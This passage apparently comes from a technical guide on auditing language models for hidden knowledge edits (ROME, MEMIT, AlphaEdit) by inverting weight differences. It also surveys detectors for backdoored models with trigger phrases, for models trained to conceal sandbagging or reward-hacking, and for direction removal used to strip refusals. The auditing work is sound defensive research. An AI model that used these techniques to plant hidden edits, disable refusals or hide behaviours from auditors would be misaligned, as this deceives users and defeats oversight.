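If the columns have a cosine of 0.9 and the rows 0.95, the matrices have a cosine of 0.855, the product of the two. Comparing the two factors separately is more informative. Comparing the rows tests the subject. The auditor should first multiply both weight differences by C, because C⁻¹ exaggerates small differences between keys. Comparing the columns tests the relation and the new object together. If the rows agree and the columns don't, the subject is probably right and the rest of the triple wrong.

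Even a correct reconstruction of the edit won't reproduce Δ exactly, because ROME generates random prefixes that affect the key and the optimisation, and the editor may have used the original code, r-ROME or different settings. The auditor can run a few dozen practice edits to learn how close a match to expect. Repeating the proposed edit with different random seeds shows how closely two runs of the same edit agree. Editing the same subject to the same new object with other templates from the shortlist shows how closely edits with the wrong relation agree with the proposed one. If the published difference agrees with the proposed edit to a degree within the first range and outside the second, the relation is almost certainly correct. If the two ranges overlap, the auditor can't distinguish these relations from the weights and should report all of them.

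No one seems to have published a test of this check. The relation classifier gives some reason to hope that the columns differ between relations, but the low figures for Llama 3 suggest that the check will work less well on that model. Testing it on twenty templates with five seeds each would take 100 edits, or a few minutes on a model the size of GPT-2 XL.

The last check looks for changes that the proposed fact doesn't explain. The auditor asks both models about other properties of the same subject and about unrelated subjects. To choose the unrelated subjects, the auditor can compute a spillover factor for each name on the candidate list and query the names with the largest values. The factor for a name with key q is (wᵀq)/(wᵀk), where w is the row direction of Δ and k is the recovered subject's key. It takes one multiplication per name, and the edit changes the output for q by r* times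 this factor. Some overlap between related subjects is normal for ROME. If many names with no connection to the Eiffel Tower have factors close to 1, the auditor should doubt either the subject or the assumption that ROME made the change.

### Detectors that start from suspected facts

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started from a given fact instead of a weight difference, and trained classifiers to detect whether the fact was the result of an edit. They gave the edited model a prompt about the fact and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token, along with the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. AdaBoost, a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees, then labeled the fact as edited or unedited. The detector doesn't need the base checkpoint. They used only paraphrases of the editing prompts because they assumed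 a defender wouldn't know the originals.

Training a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts was enough to detect ROME edits well. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 98.0 on zsRE and 90.7 on CounterFact for GPT-J, and 96.6 and 92.7 for GPT-2 XL. The same kind of classifier trained on the unedited models scored between 46 and 50, about chance. Detection worked because ROME makes the model unusually confident in the new answer, which is the same effect KSTER's entropy score relies on. MEMIT edits were harder to detect, with scores from 74 to 89.

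Precision would be lower in an audit, where nearly every fact on the list is unedited. For GPT-J on CounterFact, precision was 91.2% and recall 90.2%. If the test set was half edited and half unedited, as the chance-level scores suggest, the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of unedited facts. An auditor who ran it on 1,000 suspected facts, one of them edited, would get about 87 false alarms. Even in the best case, GPT-J on zsRE, the auditor would get about 14 false alarms.

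The detector also needs the edited fact to be on its starting list, an assumption that the EditScope paper, largely by the same researchers, later called impractical. An auditor with both checkpoints can use KSTER to supply the list. The subject search and prompt ranking narrow the possibilities to about 20 facts, and at the measured rate the detector would wrongly flag one or two of them. It would probably also flag the competing prompts about the same subject, because the edit made the model more confident on those too. The detector therefore gives additional evidence of whether an edit affected these answers, but repeating the edit is a better test of which prompt the editor used.

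The detector is most useful when subtraction doesn't give a clean result. Youssef and colleagues trained it on edits to the original GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and tested it on edits to instruction-tuned versions, whose weights had changed in further training. Performance on ROME edits hardly changed. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, the F1 score was 95, compared with 96.6 when the training and test edits came from the same model. When the test facts also came from a different dataset than the training facts, the ROME scores were between 83 and 91. So someone who suspects a particular falsehood in a fine-tuned model can test for it without the exact base model, provided they know which editing method to train on.

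## What changes when several facts were edited?

An editor who wants to change several facts can run ROME several times. Each run adds another column times another row to the same matrix, so after N edits the difference is

Δ = r₁k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁) + … + r_N k_NᵀC⁻¹ / (k_NᵀC⁻¹k_N)

Here kᵢ is the key of the i-th edit, and rᵢ is its residual, measured against the matrix just before that edit. This sum has rank N as long as the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. That is almost certain for a modest number of different subjects, because the vectors have thousands of entries. The auditor can therefore count the edits by computing the rank of Δ.

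The SVD still splits Δ into N pieces, but each piece mixes several facts, because singular vectors are always orthogonal while keys and residuals generally are not.

Suppose that C is the identity matrix and that an editor makes two edits. The first has key (1, 0, 0) and residual (3, 1), and the second has key (0, 1, 0) and residual (1, 3). Then

Δ = [[3, 1, 0], [1, 3, 0]]

The singular values are 4 and 2, and the row vectors are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Each row vector is an equal mixture of the two edited subjects' keys. An unrelated subject with key (1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.82 with the first row vector, while both edited subjects have 0.71. An auditor who compared candidates with only the first row vector would therefore pick the unrelated subject.

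Together, though, the two row vectors span the same plane as the two keys. Both edited keys lie entirely in this plane, while the unrelated key has only 82% of its length in it, so the auditor can identify the subjects by testing candidates against the whole plane.

### How MEMIT edits many facts

Repeated ROME edits soon damage a model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022) found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to ten CounterFact edits and got worse from 32 onwards. After 10,000 edits, the new object was more probable than the old one in only 50.2% of cases, compared with 98.9% for their method, MEMIT.

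MEMIT spreads each edit over several neighbouring layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). If six neighbouring down-projection matrices have changed and the changes all have the same rank, the edits were probably made with MEMIT, since repeated ROME edits with a fixed layer setting change only one matrix.

The method first finds, for each fact, a change to the hidden state after the last edited layer that makes the model give the new object. It then works upwards from the lowest edited layer and assigns each layer part of that change. The residual at layer l is the part of the change still missing, divided by L − l + 1, where L is the last edited layer. In GPT-J, layer 3 is assigned a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest.

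Meng and colleagues measure the model's activations again after editing each layer, so the gap shrinks with each edit and the layers contribute roughly equal parts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) instead describes the gap as the same at every layer, with only the denominator changing, which would make the six shares add up to 2.45 times the intended change.

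Within one layer, let the columns of K be the N keys and the columns of R the N residuals. MEMIT's update is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but that ROME imposes the new output as an exact constraint, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. A MEMIT edit therefore moves each output towards its target without quite reaching it.

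The update is easier to invert in another form. Write I for the identity matrix and G for KᵀC⁻¹K, an N × N matrix that records how much the keys overlap. Then

KᵀC⁻¹ (C + K Kᵀ) = Kᵀ + G Kᵀ = (I + G) Kᵀ

Multiplying by (I + G)⁻¹ on the left and by (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, so

Δ = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

Sun and colleagues obtain the same result from a standard formula, the Woodbury identity. C now stands at the right-hand end, as in ROME's update, and multiplying by C removes it:

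ΔC = R (I + G)⁻¹ Kᵀ

Every row of ΔC is a linear combination of the edited keys. If the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too, the rows span the same space as the keys.

The rank is a less reliable count of edited facts for MEMIT. Two edits about the same subject have the same or nearly the same key, since the key hardly depends on the prompt, so the rank may count subjects instead of facts. The rank also can't exceed the length of a residual, which is 4,096 in GPT-J. After the 10,000 edits in the MEMIT experiments, at most a 4,096-dimensional subspace of the key space could be recovered from Δ.

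### Finding the subjects

To score a candidate with key q, KSTER takes the N row vectors w₁, …, w_N from the SVD of ΔC and computes

score = √((w₁ᵀq)² + … + (w_Nᵀq)²) / ‖q‖

A name's score is the share of its key's length that lies inside the recovered space. With N = 1, the score reduces to the absolute cosine used for a single ROME edit. KSTER then reports the N names with the highest scores. Because there are also N true subjects, every missed subject means one wrong name in the output.

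KSTER reads only the shallowest edited layer, probably because MEMIT edits the shallowest layer first. A key depends on all the layers below it. When MEMIT reaches layer 4 of GPT-J, it has already changed layer 3, so the base model no longer gives exactly the keys used in the update. Nothing below layer 3 has changed, so the base model's keys are exact there.

The auditor could also use the deeper layers by computing the candidates' keys with the edited checkpoint. By the time MEMIT edits a layer, the edited layers below it have their final weights, so the edited checkpoint reproduces the keys MEMIT used. That would give six rankings of the same names instead of one. This works only if all the facts were edited in a single batch, because a second batch changes the lower layers again.

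Sun and colleagues edited 10, 50 or 100 facts at once with MEMIT and searched a list of about 2,000 names. Each cell below gives KSTER's recall, then the recall of the baseline that compares only the two models' outputs, both averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and model | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.68 |
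| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.59 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.69 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.58 |

At 100 edits, the baseline's recall on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 drops to between 0.58 and 0.69, while KSTER's hardly changes. Choosing 100 names at random would give a recall of about 0.05, so the baseline still does far better than chance. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the outputs that overlap as the batch grows. Each edit slightly affects answers about other subjects, and a hundred small effects can change the answer about an unedited name as much as one edit changes the answer about an edited name. The gap between the two methods at 100 edits is the clearest evidence that an auditor benefits from having the weights. With a single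 ROME edit, the baseline did almost as well.

### Several batches in a row

A publisher may also edit in batches over time, and the auditor may hold only the first and last checkpoints. MEMIT then protects its earlier edits by adding their keys to the matrix that it inverts. In the notation of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, the update for a new batch with keys K₁, after earlier batches with keys K_p, is

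Δ = R K₁ᵀ A⁻¹, where A = C + K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ

Multiplying the total weight difference by C still works. Since C equals A minus the other two terms, K₁ᵀA⁻¹C is K₁ᵀ minus a matrix whose rows are combinations of old and new keys. The rows of the total difference times C therefore lie in the span of the keys from all the batches. The shallowest edited layer has a further advantage because later batches don't change its keys.

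Sun and colleagues tested this with two to ten batches of 100 edits, using the accumulated weight difference. Recall stayed between 0.94 and 1.00 for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on all three models and both datasets. After ten batches, however, KSTER returns 1,000 names. If the candidate list still had about 2,000 entries, a random choice would find half of the edited subjects at that point, compared with 10% to 15% after two or three batches. The results for two or three batches are therefore more informative.

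### Separating the residuals

Even after we find the subjects, the new answers are still mixed together in Δ. Each column of the SVD combines all the residuals, so projecting one onto the vocabulary could produce a mix of several answers.

Once the auditor knows the keys, the formula allows a clean separation. Multiplying Δ by K gives

ΔK = R (I + G)⁻¹ G

and undoing the two factors on the right gives

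R = ΔK G⁻¹ (I + G)

The i-th column of R is the residual for the i-th subject. This follows from the MEMIT formula, but nobody seems to have tested it as a recovery procedure.

Multiplying Δ by the subject's key returns the exact residual for a single ROME edit, but may not when there are several edits. Suppose there are two edits, with 1 on the diagonal of G and 0.5 elsewhere. Then Δk₁ equals 0.47 r₁ + 0.13 r₂, which is a shortened version of the first residual with part of the second fact mixed in. The correction G⁻¹(I + G) removes both errors.

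The shortening is probably substantial in practice. Meng and colleagues set C to λ times the average of k kᵀ over ordinary text, with a typical λ of 15,000. Averaged over the keys in that sample, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries in a key divided by λ, which for GPT-J is 16,384 / 15,000, or about 1.1. A single edit produces a fraction g / (1 + g) of the requested change, where g is kᵀC⁻¹k for the edited key, so an edit with an average key would produce about half of it. Keys at the end of a subject's name may be more unusual than the average token's, which would make g larger and the edit more complete.

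The auditor therefore needs the right λ as well as the right C. The scale of C does not affect the subject search and cancels in ROME's update, but it matters here because G is added to an identity matrix. A wrong λ gives the residuals the wrong lengths and, when keys overlap, leaves them partly mixed.

The formula for repeated ROME edits to one matrix is slightly different and doesn't depend on the scale of C. If D is the diagonal part of G, then Δ = R D⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, so R = ΔK G⁻¹D.

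The larger difficulty is that the auditor has only approximate keys, and C⁻¹ magnifies their errors. MEMIT averages its keys over random prefixes as ROME does, so averaging should help the auditor here too. The auditor can then project each key onto the recovered space. The editor's keys lie entirely in that space, so the projection discards only error. It would remove nearly all of the error if the errors pointed in random directions, but they are probably less random than that, because a template shifts different subjects' keys in similar ways.

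Wrong names do more harm. At a recall of 0.95, five of the hundred names on the list are wrong and five edited subjects are missing. The formula divides Δ among the keys it receives, so the missing subjects' residuals end up partly in other columns. It makes sense to check the scores first and be wary of residuals for low-scoring names.

The value-side methods described earlier for a single edit then apply to each recovered residual. MEMIT chose the underlying change for the hidden state after the last edited layer (layer 8 in GPT-J), so an auditor who adds a residual to a running model should add it there, even if it came from layer 3. If two facts about one subject have identical keys, they cannot be separated, because Δ contains only the sum of their residuals.

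### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit replaces C⁻¹ with a projection matrix P that removes the directions in which ordinary keys are large. Fang and colleagues compute K₀K₀ᵀ from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and build P from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01. In the description given by *FisherEdit* (2026), directions above the threshold count as occupied and the editor uses only the rest. The first update in a layer is

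Δ = R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀP

The rows of Δ span the space of the projected keys PK, and the rest of each key does not affect Δ. Sun and colleagues therefore take the SVD of Δ directly, without multiplying by C, and multiply each candidate's key by P before computing its score. Even without the full key, recall in their tests was between 0.93 and 1.00 for batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits, while the output-only baseline fell to between 0.43 and 0.55 at 100 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The same formula separates the residuals, with KᵀPK in place of G.

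## When does the inversion fail or mislead?

Every recovery step so far relies on a clean subtraction, on ROME having made the change, and on a candidate list that includes the edited subject. A published checkpoint can violate any of these conditions. Few experiments test the effects of such violations, but ROME's formula allows estimates for several cases.

### Rounding in the saved weights

Developers usually publish models in 16-bit numbers, so an editor has to round W + Δ when saving it. The auditor's subtraction then gives Δ + E, where E holds the rounding errors. E has no simple pattern, so the difference has full rank. KSTER first infers the number of edits from the rank, so a program that counted every nonzero singular value would report about 4,096 edits in a GPT-J matrix instead of one.

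The auditor should therefore count only the singular values that stand clearly above the noise. The noise level depends on the number format. The standard 16-bit float has 11 significant binary digits, so for weights near 0.01, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻¹⁷ apart, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step, its standard deviation is the step divided by √12, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. A random m × n matrix whose entries have standard deviation s has a largest singular value of about s(√m + √n). For a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix, this gives

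2.2 × 10⁻⁶ × (64 + 128) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴

The edit Δ maps k to the residual r*, so its singular value is at least ‖r*‖ / ‖k‖. A base matrix with random weights of about 0.01 maps a key to an output 0.01 × 64 = 0.64 times as long. If the residual is as long as the old output, the edit's singular value is at least 0.64, about 1,500 times the noise. If the residual is a tenth as long, the singular value is at least 0.064, about 150 times the noise.

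Other formats are coarser. Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has three fewer significant bits. The integer rows below assume a scheme that divides the range from −0.04 to 0.04 into equal steps, with 127 on each side of zero for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits.

| Format | Typical error per weight | Largest singular value of the noise | Edit of size 0.64 compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit float | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 1,500 times |
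| Bfloat16 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0034 | 190 times |
| 8-bit integer | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.017 | 37 times |
| 4-bit integer | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.32 | 2 times |

An edit should be easy to see in a 16-bit checkpoint and usually visible in an 8-bit one, but a 4-bit copy might hide it. There seems to be no published test of KSTER on rounded checkpoints, so these are estimates from a simplified model of the weights.

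Rounding can also make it harder to find the edited layer. If the original model is stored as 32-bit numbers and the edited copy as 16-bit, every matrix differs slightly. The auditor should convert the original to the same format with the same program before subtracting, so that the unedited matrices cancel exactly.

The subject search is more sensitive to rounding than these ratios suggest, because multiplying by C magnifies the noise in the directions where ordinary keys are large. KSTER multiplies the whole difference by C and then takes the SVD. Suppose that a share f of the keys' squared length lies along C's largest direction, and that the edited key has a typical length L. Averaged over the keys that went into C, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries, 16,384. In ΔC, the edit's piece then has a size of

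0.64 L² / 16,384 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ L²

while the 16-bit noise along C's largest direction has a size of

64 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ × f L² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ f L²

The noise is larger if f is above about 0.28. The auditor can compute f by dividing C's largest eigenvalue by the sum of all its eigenvalues.

It is safer to take the SVD of Δ first, keep only the first row vector w, and then multiply w by C. Both orders give the same answer without noise, but with noise, taking the SVD first reduces the error by a factor of 64, the square root of the number of rows, because the first component of the SVD combines evidence from all 4,096 rows. At f = 0.28, the recovered key would be off by about one degree in a 16-bit checkpoint.

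In the 8-bit case, the same calculation gives an error of about 33 degrees, which could change the ranking of candidates. The auditor could then switch to the other comparison, which corrects the candidates' keys instead of w. This keeps the rounding noise small but magnifies the difference between the editor's averaged key and the auditor's approximation of it. Practice edits in the same format would show which comparison works better.

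Unusually large edits can prevent the entropy score from picking out the editor's prompt. The original ROME code sometimes produces an enormous Δ, and *Rebuilding ROME* shows a typical result, in which the edited model keeps repeating one word. Such a model has low entropy on almost any prompt, not just the editor's. Rounding is not a problem for these edits, and the row still contains the subject's key.

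### A wrong base or later training

The auditor may subtract the wrong original, such as an earlier release of the same model. The publisher may also have trained the model further before or after the edit. In each case, the subtraction gives the edit plus a matrix T of all the other changes.

The edit still dominates the first piece of the SVD if its singular value g is much larger than T's largest singular value, ‖T‖. A standard result on perturbed matrices limits the angle θ between the true and recovered row directions:

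sin θ ≤ ‖T‖ / (g − ‖T‖)

If the other changes are a tenth as strong as the edit, the angle is at most about 6 degrees. If they are a third as strong, it can reach 30 degrees. These limits apply to w before it is multiplied by C. The multiplication can widen the angle, as it does with rounding noise.

Youssef and colleagues also ran tests without a base checkpoint, the extreme case in which T is the whole original matrix. The first piece nearly matched the edit in GPT-2 XL but not in Llama 3, so an auditor of GPT-2 XL should be able to find a typical ROME edit even with a poor choice of base. For Llama 3, the base needs to be much closer to the model the editor started from.

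*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, measures the size of T after ordinary training by comparing the weights before and after a run. No weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights, whether training changed all the weights or used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. The overall change with LoRA was about a seventh as large as with full training.

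A 1% change to weights near 0.01 is 0.0001. If every entry of a GPT-J-sized matrix changed by that amount in a random direction, ‖T‖ would be about 0.0001 × 192, or 0.02, and an edit with g = 0.64 would stand out clearly. If the changes instead formed a rank-one pattern, ‖T‖ would be 0.0001 × 8,192, or 0.82, which is larger than the edit. Real training falls somewhere in between, so the auditor can't tell from the total amount of change whether the edit is still visible.

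Further training usually changes all layers, while ROME changes one, so the auditor can estimate T, the weight change from further training, from the neighbouring layers. If the first singular value of one layer's down-projection difference is far above the second, and the neighbouring layers have no such gap, that layer probably contains an edit. This test follows from the algebra, but nobody seems to have tried it on edits followed by further training.

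Training also changes the keys, because it changes the layers below the edited one. If the publisher fine-tuned the model before editing it, the auditor should compute the candidates' keys with the published checkpoint, whose lower layers are the ones the editor used. If the publisher trained the model after editing it, neither the original nor the published checkpoint reproduces the editor's keys exactly, and the right name will score lower than usual.

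### Rank-one changes from other sources

A rank-one difference isn't proof of a ROME edit, since several common procedures produce one.

LoRA writes its change to a matrix as BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so r = 1 gives a rank-one change. LoRA usually changes many matrices. For example, the adapters in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) modify every linear layer except the embeddings. But a developer can train fewer matrices. The experiments in *Why Steering Works* (2026) change only MLP down-projections, the type of matrix that ROME edits. A rank-one LoRA trained on a single down-projection would match a ROME edit in both rank and location.

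The row vector could still distinguish a ROME edit from a rank-one LoRA. The gradient of a training loss with respect to W is a sum with one term per token, and each term is a column times that token's key. Plain gradient descent on a rank-one LoRA therefore adds a weighted sum of training keys, with no C⁻¹ factor, to the row's starting values, which are usually random. A ROME row should match one subject's key much better after multiplication by C, while a LoRA row usually shouldn't match any single key well. But if the training text was all about one subject, the LoRA row might match that subject's key, probably better without multiplying by C. The auditor would then name the right subject but mistake the LoRA for a ROME edit.

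MEND's trained network turns a gradient into changes to several matrices. The gradient's rank can be anywhere from one to the number of tokens in the training example. Because the network transforms the gradient, the rows of the changes probably won't match any subject's key, with or without C. The value side may still be useful, since EditScope also works on MEND edits.

**Removing a direction.** Some developers change a model's behaviour by deleting one direction from everything that its layers write to the hidden state. They may do this to stop a model from refusing requests, because refusals can depend on a single direction, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. If d is the direction, with length one, the new matrix is W − d dᵀW, so

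Δ = −d (dᵀW)

Removing a direction d from a model's weights produces a rank-one difference in every matrix it changes, with the same column direction in all of them. The row direction is dᵀW, which the auditor can calculate from the base checkpoint. Let u be the column direction of Δ. If uᵀW is parallel to the row of Δ, and multiplying uᵀ by the edited matrix gives zero, the change is almost certainly a removed direction.

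| Source of the change | Matrices that change | Same output direction in all of them? | Does the row of ΔC match a subject's key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP down-projection | Only one matrix changes | Yes |
| Rank-one LoRA | Usually every linear layer except the embeddings | Not in general | Usually not |
| MEND | Several | Not in general | Probably not |
| Removing a direction | Many that write to the hidden state | Yes | No, the row is parallel to uᵀW |

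These signatures follow from how each method computes its change, and there seems to be no experiment that uses them to sort unknown checkpoints. Holmov and colleagues also suggest detecting edits from the set of weights that ROME and MEMIT edits have in common. It's unclear whether this set is specific to those two editors without the same test on LoRA or MEND changes.

### Reading differences that match no known pattern

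Most modified models come from ordinary fine-tuning, and their weight differences won't fit any row of the table. More general methods can describe some of these changes, but they usually identify a topic or behaviour rather than an exact fact.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also start from the SVD of the weight difference. For each layer, they take the 20 leading output directions from the MLP down-projection and another 20 from the matrix that produces the attention output. They run ordinary text through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. They flag any later input that produces a cosine outside the recorded range.

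They tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The method flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses in eight of nine setups and 67% in the other, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. They attribute the weaker result to trigger words that were common in the ordinary text. On models trained to forget a topic, the method detected between 36% and 95% of the responses about that topic. When they used the fine-tuned weights alone instead of the weight difference, results ranged from perfect to near chance, depending on the model.

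The same directions can show what training changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 summarise those with the most extreme cosines for each direction. Many summaries for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji, and the researchers confirmed that Qwen used emoji in half of 50 suitable responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This kind of audit can only reveal behaviour that occurs in the text collection. An edit to a little-known band would go unnoticed if no conversation mentioned the band.

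Goel and colleagues train a model to describe its own changes. They made 4,760 rank-one LoRA changes, each teaching a model to bring up one hidden topic when a user's message began with a secret code. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of these changes to make a changed model name its topic. On the 100 held-out changes, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 4.76 out of 5 on average with this adapter, compared with 1.21 for asking the model without it. But an adapter trained on hidden-topic changes scored only 1.25 on changes made from news stories.

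Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit number in the trigger instead of the topic, and these got 0 of 100 right for each of five models. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to find than the behaviour it sets off, just as it's hard to find the input that produces a given cryptographic hash. For a ROME edit, the subject plays the role of the trigger. An auditor can recover it because ROME's formula puts the subject's key directly into the weights, and the auditor can test a list of names against that key. The auditor has neither advantage when a behaviour emerges from ordinary training.

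Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this approach to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and eight kinds of training behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that they had been trained not to admit. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, against 53% with the next best tool. The adapter generalises much better than the earlier one, but it also produces false reports. In a test for deliberate underperformance, 33% of its responses on two models with this behaviour described it, but so did 15.8% of its responses on models without it. On a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 specific behaviours but never the overall aim.

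In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) read the weights without running the base model. Many pairs B and A give the same LoRA update, and ROME's unknown scale c is the rank-one case of this ambiguity. They therefore convert each update to a standard form and train a transformer to predict from it what the adapter does and how well it performs.

None of these methods seems to have been tested on ROME edits. For a single ROME edit, EditScope, which applies a similar idea to the new object, is the more direct choice. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that a general language model asked to interpret a weight difference may guess correctly from background knowledge, so a right answer doesn't show that it read the weights. An auditor can check this by asking the model to interpret the difference from an unrelated practice edit. If the model gives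 the same answer, the answer didn't come from the weights.

### Deciding that the subject is missing from the list

KSTER always returns as many names as the number of edits it counts, whether or not any of them is right. Sun and colleagues assume that the edited subject is on the list, so their recall figures don't show what happens when it's missing. To decide whether a top score means anything, the auditor needs to know how high a wrong name can score when the right one is missing. Known edits can provide this:

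1. Choose a few hundred subjects of the kinds an editor might target, and make a practice ROME edit for each at the layer in question.
2. Recover the key from each practice edit, score the whole candidate list against it, and record the score of the right name.
3. Remove the right name and record the best score among the names that remain.
4. Use the highest score from step 3 as the threshold.

Suppose the real edit's subject is missing from the list but is otherwise like the n practice subjects. Its best wrong score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 practice edits, this bound is 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan use the same kind of argument to bound their false alarm rate. They monitor t directions and both ends of each range, so their bound after n − 1 samples is about 2t/n.

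The scores from step 2 show how often the threshold would reject a right answer. Suppose the right names scored between 0.81 and 0.97 in the practice edits, and the best wrong names never scored above 0.62. An audit with a top score of 0.88 has probably found the subject, and one with a top score of 0.55 probably has the wrong list. A score of 0.70 falls between the two ranges. It might come from an alias or a closely related name, so the auditor should add similar names to the list and run the search again.

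The auditor can get the scores for steps 2 and 3 with less compute by using the earlier edit-free test, which compares the listed names' averaged keys with their template keys. The auditor should also run a few real edits in the same file format to include the effect of rounding.

The threshold applies only to the conditions under which it was set. A longer list gives wrong names more chances to score well, so the auditor should set the threshold with the same list, template and layer as in the real search. The practice subjects also need to resemble the real one, because a threshold set with the names of people and cities may not suit a description like "first man who landed on the moon", whose key could behave differently. The 1% error rate is for one audit, so a platform that checked 1,000 ROME-edited checkpoints whose subjects were missing from its list could expect up to about ten wrong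 names.

If the top score falls below the threshold, the subject may be missing from the list, the publisher may have trained the model after the edit, or the change may have come from another procedure. Sun and colleagues also report that an editor can disguise an edit's subject signature, though this does some harm to the model.

If the subject is missing from the list, the auditor can search running text instead. Each token in a large text collection has a key at the edited layer, which the auditor can compare with the recovered key. The best matches should come from passages that mention the edited subject, even if it has no proper name. For instance, a sentence about the first man who landed on the moon would produce a key at "moon" close to the one in the moon-landing edit, and the auditor could identify the subject from that sentence. This needs one pass through the text, similar to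 the one that estimates C, and a new threshold based on practice edits and the same text. As far as published work shows, nobody has tried this on ROME edits, and it can only find subjects that the text mentions in words close to the editor's.
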